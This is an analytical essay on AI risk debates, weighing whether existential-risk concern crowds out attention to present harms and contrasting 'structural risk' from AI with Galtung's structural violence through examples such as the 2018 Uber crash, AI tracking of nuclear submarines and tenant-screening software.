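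Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first study it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third study found no such effect, and participants in all its groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

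This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not push other worries out of people's minds, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that existential risk has captured the public's attention. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

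Buolamwini, however, objects that playing down existing harms shifts resources and lawmakers' attention to hypothetical ones. A survey experiment on public concern would not detect this shift, because a minister could draft a bill on superintelligence while most voters worried about their jobs.

There is less evidence about policy, and the two sides sometimes read the same facts differently. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most advanced AI models. Bareis and colleagues treat the bill as a sign that fear of catastrophe was shaping policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it and signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued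 to receive funding. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's six co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their paper therefore does not come from a neutral party, although the laws it cites are on the public record.

These examples show that lawmakers did not abandon present harm, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. A vetoed bill still takes up hearings and staff time. Bareis and colleagues write that spending on one possible future "inevitably" takes resources from some other issue. That is true of a fixed budget, but concern about AI could also enlarge the budget. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about a rogue AI might think useless.

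Some critics have changed their minds. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying he was wrong to fear that existential risk would be a distraction. He now thinks it has not been one, either in public opinion or among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He also thinks that people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is the judgement of one well-informed observer, and a proper test would track grants and legislative agendas over several years. Critics who claim that existential risk draws away money and lawmaking bear the burden of proof, and so far they have not shown that it draws away much of either.

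### Should present harm come first?

Buolamwini writes that existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real. As a claim about the size of the harm, this does not follow. A present harm counts in full and a possible harm is discounted by its probability, but the possible harm can easily still be larger. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a much higher probability, with a median of 5%, that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

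Harm today does not make a greater harm tomorrow less likely. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu, compares treating present harm as a reason to doubt future harm to dismissing fears of an economic collapse because the stock market fell half a percent yesterday. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", relies on the familiar risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Extinction also differs from other harms because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

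The critics' best reply is that nobody knows how probable an AI catastrophe is. Jecker and colleagues quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on existential risk, who admits that there are no actuarial statistics for it, unlike for asteroid strikes. If any guess is acceptable, a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh every real one, and the people whom AI harms today will always have to wait. Jecker and colleagues cite the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's question of why anyone would pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". With present harm, by contrast, an investigator can find the people affected, identify the cause and check whether a remedy worked.

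This objection is stronger against precise calculations than against taking the risk seriously, because not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. Jecker and colleagues also argue that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who would have been born later are not wronged by never existing. This weakens Toby Ord's case for focusing on the long term, which appeals to the millions of generations still to come. But it doesn't apply to the eight billion people already alive, whom extinction would kill.

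Present harm has a better claim to priority when the question is who owes what to whom. A hospital whose triage software leaves patients without care has a duty to fix or withdraw it, whatever the probability of human extinction. Most of the people Buolamwini describes as excoded could appeal to a similar duty. But that duty falls on whoever runs or sells the system. A government or charity that has harmed nobody cannot use it to decide whether to spend a limited sum on auditing triage software or on preventing a catastrophe. Galtung faced the same kind of choice between the deaths of his own day and a possible nuclear war, and he warned against giving all one's attention to either.

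## Structural risk from AI compared with structural violence

Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophe also use the word "structural", but for a different problem from Galtung's. They fear that AI could help cause a war or some other disaster that nobody wants, even if nobody misuses it and no machine goes wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to cover such cases.

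### The last step in the causal chain

At the time, analysts usually divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had traced such accidents to poor design and listed five research problems for engineers.

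Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents useful, but thought it drew attention only to the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. People who look only at that step tend to propose ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, which gives governments more points at which to intervene.

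Zwetsloot and Dafoe's model case of structural risk is the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers had planned to move their armies by rail, on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive and uncertain governments into a continental war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates how a technology can contribute to war in this way but does not prove that railways did so in 1914.

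To see how harm might have been avoided, someone thinking about misuse imagines a criminal with different motives or no access to the technology, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Someone taking the structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing only one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. A more patient general in 1914 would still have faced the same mobilization timetables, both his own army's and those across the border. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Galtung similarly said that a feudal hierarchy does harm regardless of who fills its posts.

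### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

AI might change a situation in ways that push even sensible leaders towards dangerous choices. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each state being sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Submarines help provide that assurance because they are hard to find. If AI could process enough data to track them, a state in a crisis might fear losing its weapons and use them first, even if it had only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI were used in the fighting.

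Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is not yet clear how plausible this is. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that even a suspected ability to destroy a rival's arsenal could upset deterrence. The 2019 article also mentions cyberattacks, where AI may help attackers more than defenders, and three economic effects: monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy.

People's circumstances also shape the AI they build. In early 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving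 unit.

The crash fits the one-agent test less well than the nuclear example does. If the engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. The test works only for the risk from self-driving cars in general, since another team under the same pressure might have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a more modest claim about Uber, that career and market pressures raised the risk and that better engineering alone would not have removed those pressures.

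Later research gives this modest claim some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose faster but unsafe AI development, even in the version of the game where that choice carried the greatest private risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such findings apply to real companies only as far as the assumptions match, and that legal liability or the commercial value of a reliable product can encourage safer development.

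*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on the history of three technological disasters to argue that an AI company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Because all three cases are disasters, they cannot show how many organisations under similar pressure avoided one.

### How later writers have used the term

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a structural perspective on AI risk, but others soon turned it into a type of risk. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) used "systemic risks" for harms that come from neither accidents nor malicious use, and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks side by side.

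Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to undo this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post written with Jess Whittlestone. They argued that any risk can be looked at structurally, including an accident or a case of misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. They thought it better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. They still found it useful to distinguish AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from risks like nuclear war that AI makes worse without being the immediate cause. In the comments, Clarke later doubted that even this distinction justified the added abstraction. He wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

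In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the computer scientist David Krueger (2023) wanted to drop the older division into accidents and misuse. He objected that "accident" suggests an unforeseeable harm and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects something in between, in which developers take a risk they should know about because most people will accept some danger to the world for a large personal benefit. Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post, but he also says the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim they advised against.

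Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under Krueger's post that "accident" often does assign blame, as when people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. He thought "structural" sounds more like nobody in particular was at fault. Critics of Galtung made the same complaint about structural violence. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point, but worried that blaming developers would suggest they only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

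Shah later led *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. It defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system. Dafoe is a co-author, and the definition is close to the 2019 test. It is stricter, however, because it excludes harms that one such change would have prevented, so the Uber crash would probably not count.

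Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside to concentrate on misuse and on misalignment, their term for an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They explain that addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but one of the structures at issue is competition between AI developers, including Google DeepMind.

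The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a related category, "systemic risks", for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI, including its effects on jobs and human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The report's category covers AI's effects on society but not social influences on AI, such as the pressure on developers to put speed before safety, which the report treats separately as an obstacle to managing risk.

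### Who gains from the structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention Galtung. They say they chose the word "structural" because social scientists contrast structure with agency. Kilian includes "power asymmetries" in his definition of structural risk, which brings him closer to Galtung's concerns, but he does not cite Galtung either. The two concepts resemble each other, but nothing in these papers suggests that one came from the other.

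Some recent uses of "structural risk" are closer to Galtung's concept than the original use was. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) applies the term to the dangers characteristic of different kinds of institution, and links monopolistic companies to greater inequality and exclusive control over resources. Other uses are further from his concept. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that people often call a risk structural when it develops through feedback loops and cascading failures, regardless of who gains or loses.

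Galtung uses "structural" to describe how harm reaches the victim without an identifiable perpetrator. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to describe what makes a harmful event more likely, and that event may have an obvious perpetrator, such as a president who orders a missile launch.

| | Structural violence | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usually happening already | Becomes likelier, but may never happen |
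| Who loses | Mostly people at the bottom | Potentially everyone, including the powerful |
| Who gains from the structure | People at the top | Nobody, in the central cases |
| Counterfactual | What people could reach with existing knowledge and resources | The same situation with one agent behaving differently |
| Remedy | Redistribute power and resources, usually against resistance | Agree on rules that bind all sides |

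The difference in who gains has the largest practical consequences. Suppose two AI companies each earn 3 if both test their systems carefully and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful company earns nothing. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each earns 1. An enforceable rule against rushing would raise each company's earnings to 3, so both have a reason to accept it.

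Suppose a landowner gets 10 from an estate and the labourers get 1, and that land reform would change this to 7 and 6. The total would rise from 11 to 13, but the landowner would lose 3 and would probably fight the reform.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that "structural risks are also collective risks", they have in mind situations like that of the two companies. Rivals can gain by reducing these risks together, as they did through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Galtung's structures are more like the estate, because the people at the top benefit from the structures and defend them.

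The economic examples in the 2019 article do not fit its conclusion very well. A company profits from its monopoly, and an employer profits from replacing workers with cheaper machines, so an appeal to mutual gain is unlikely to persuade either. In these cases structural risk looks much more like structural violence, and the remedy would have to overcome resistance from those who profit.

### A tenant-screening algorithm

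Suppose most landlords in a city buy the same screening software, which gives a low score to anyone a landlord has ever taken to court, even if the tenant won. One landlord after another refuses a family with such a record, and the family ends up in a shelter although it could pay the rent.

If the city has enough homes, this is structural violence in Galtung's sense, because the family's condition is worse than it needs to be and no single landlord has caused it. If the city has too few homes, the shortage may be the avoidable harm, and the software makes the same families bear it repeatedly. The landlords gain, or believe they do, by avoiding tenants they consider risky, and the software company collects fees.

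The result of the one-agent test depends on which agent changes. If one landlord stops using the software, the family gets one more chance to rent, but if the software company corrects the score, the family can rent almost anywhere. Shah and colleagues treat a similar case, software that rejects a disproportionate number of loan applications from minority groups, as misalignment, which is a fault in one system. But if landlords would switch suppliers to keep the harsher score, correcting one product achieves little, and the harm is structural by this test too.

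"Risk" is an odd word for something that is already happening to the family. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* would not cover their case, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable AI and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had included.

Since the landlords have little to gain from a change, the remedy probably has to come from the law. American civil rights law has long let people challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended the harm, much as Galtung judges a structure by its consequences. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that the Trump administration is moving to eliminate a 50-year-old civil rights enforcement standard, apparently the one that allows these challenges. Fourteen state attorneys general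 have said they will keep enforcing the existing protections.

Tenants can also win money from companies that profit at their expense. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved a settlement in a case about software for setting rents. The renters got that money by suing, and an appeal to shared interests would hardly have produced it.

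### Insecure nuclear forces

In the leading example of structural risk from AI, two rival states can each use AI to find many of the other's missile submarines. Galtung would call this latent violence. The violence would be direct rather than structural, like the nuclear war he feared in Europe, because a government would give the order to launch.

It passes the one-agent test fairly well. A calmer president in one country would reduce the danger somewhat, but the other country's leaders would still fear losing their submarines and might still strike first. Both countries would be safer if they agreed not to track each other's submarines and each could check that the other complied. Kilian suggests that states could also agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and early-warning systems, where a failure could be catastrophic.

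The mutual gain depends on the two sides being roughly equal. If only one country can find the other's submarines, it gains powerful leverage and may refuse to give it up, even though a frightened rival might attack. The one-agent test then gives a different answer, because the country with the advantage could remove most of the danger by itself. Rank also matters for countries without nuclear weapons. Their people could die in such a war, but their governments have no submarines to bargain with and would depend on an agreement that others made.
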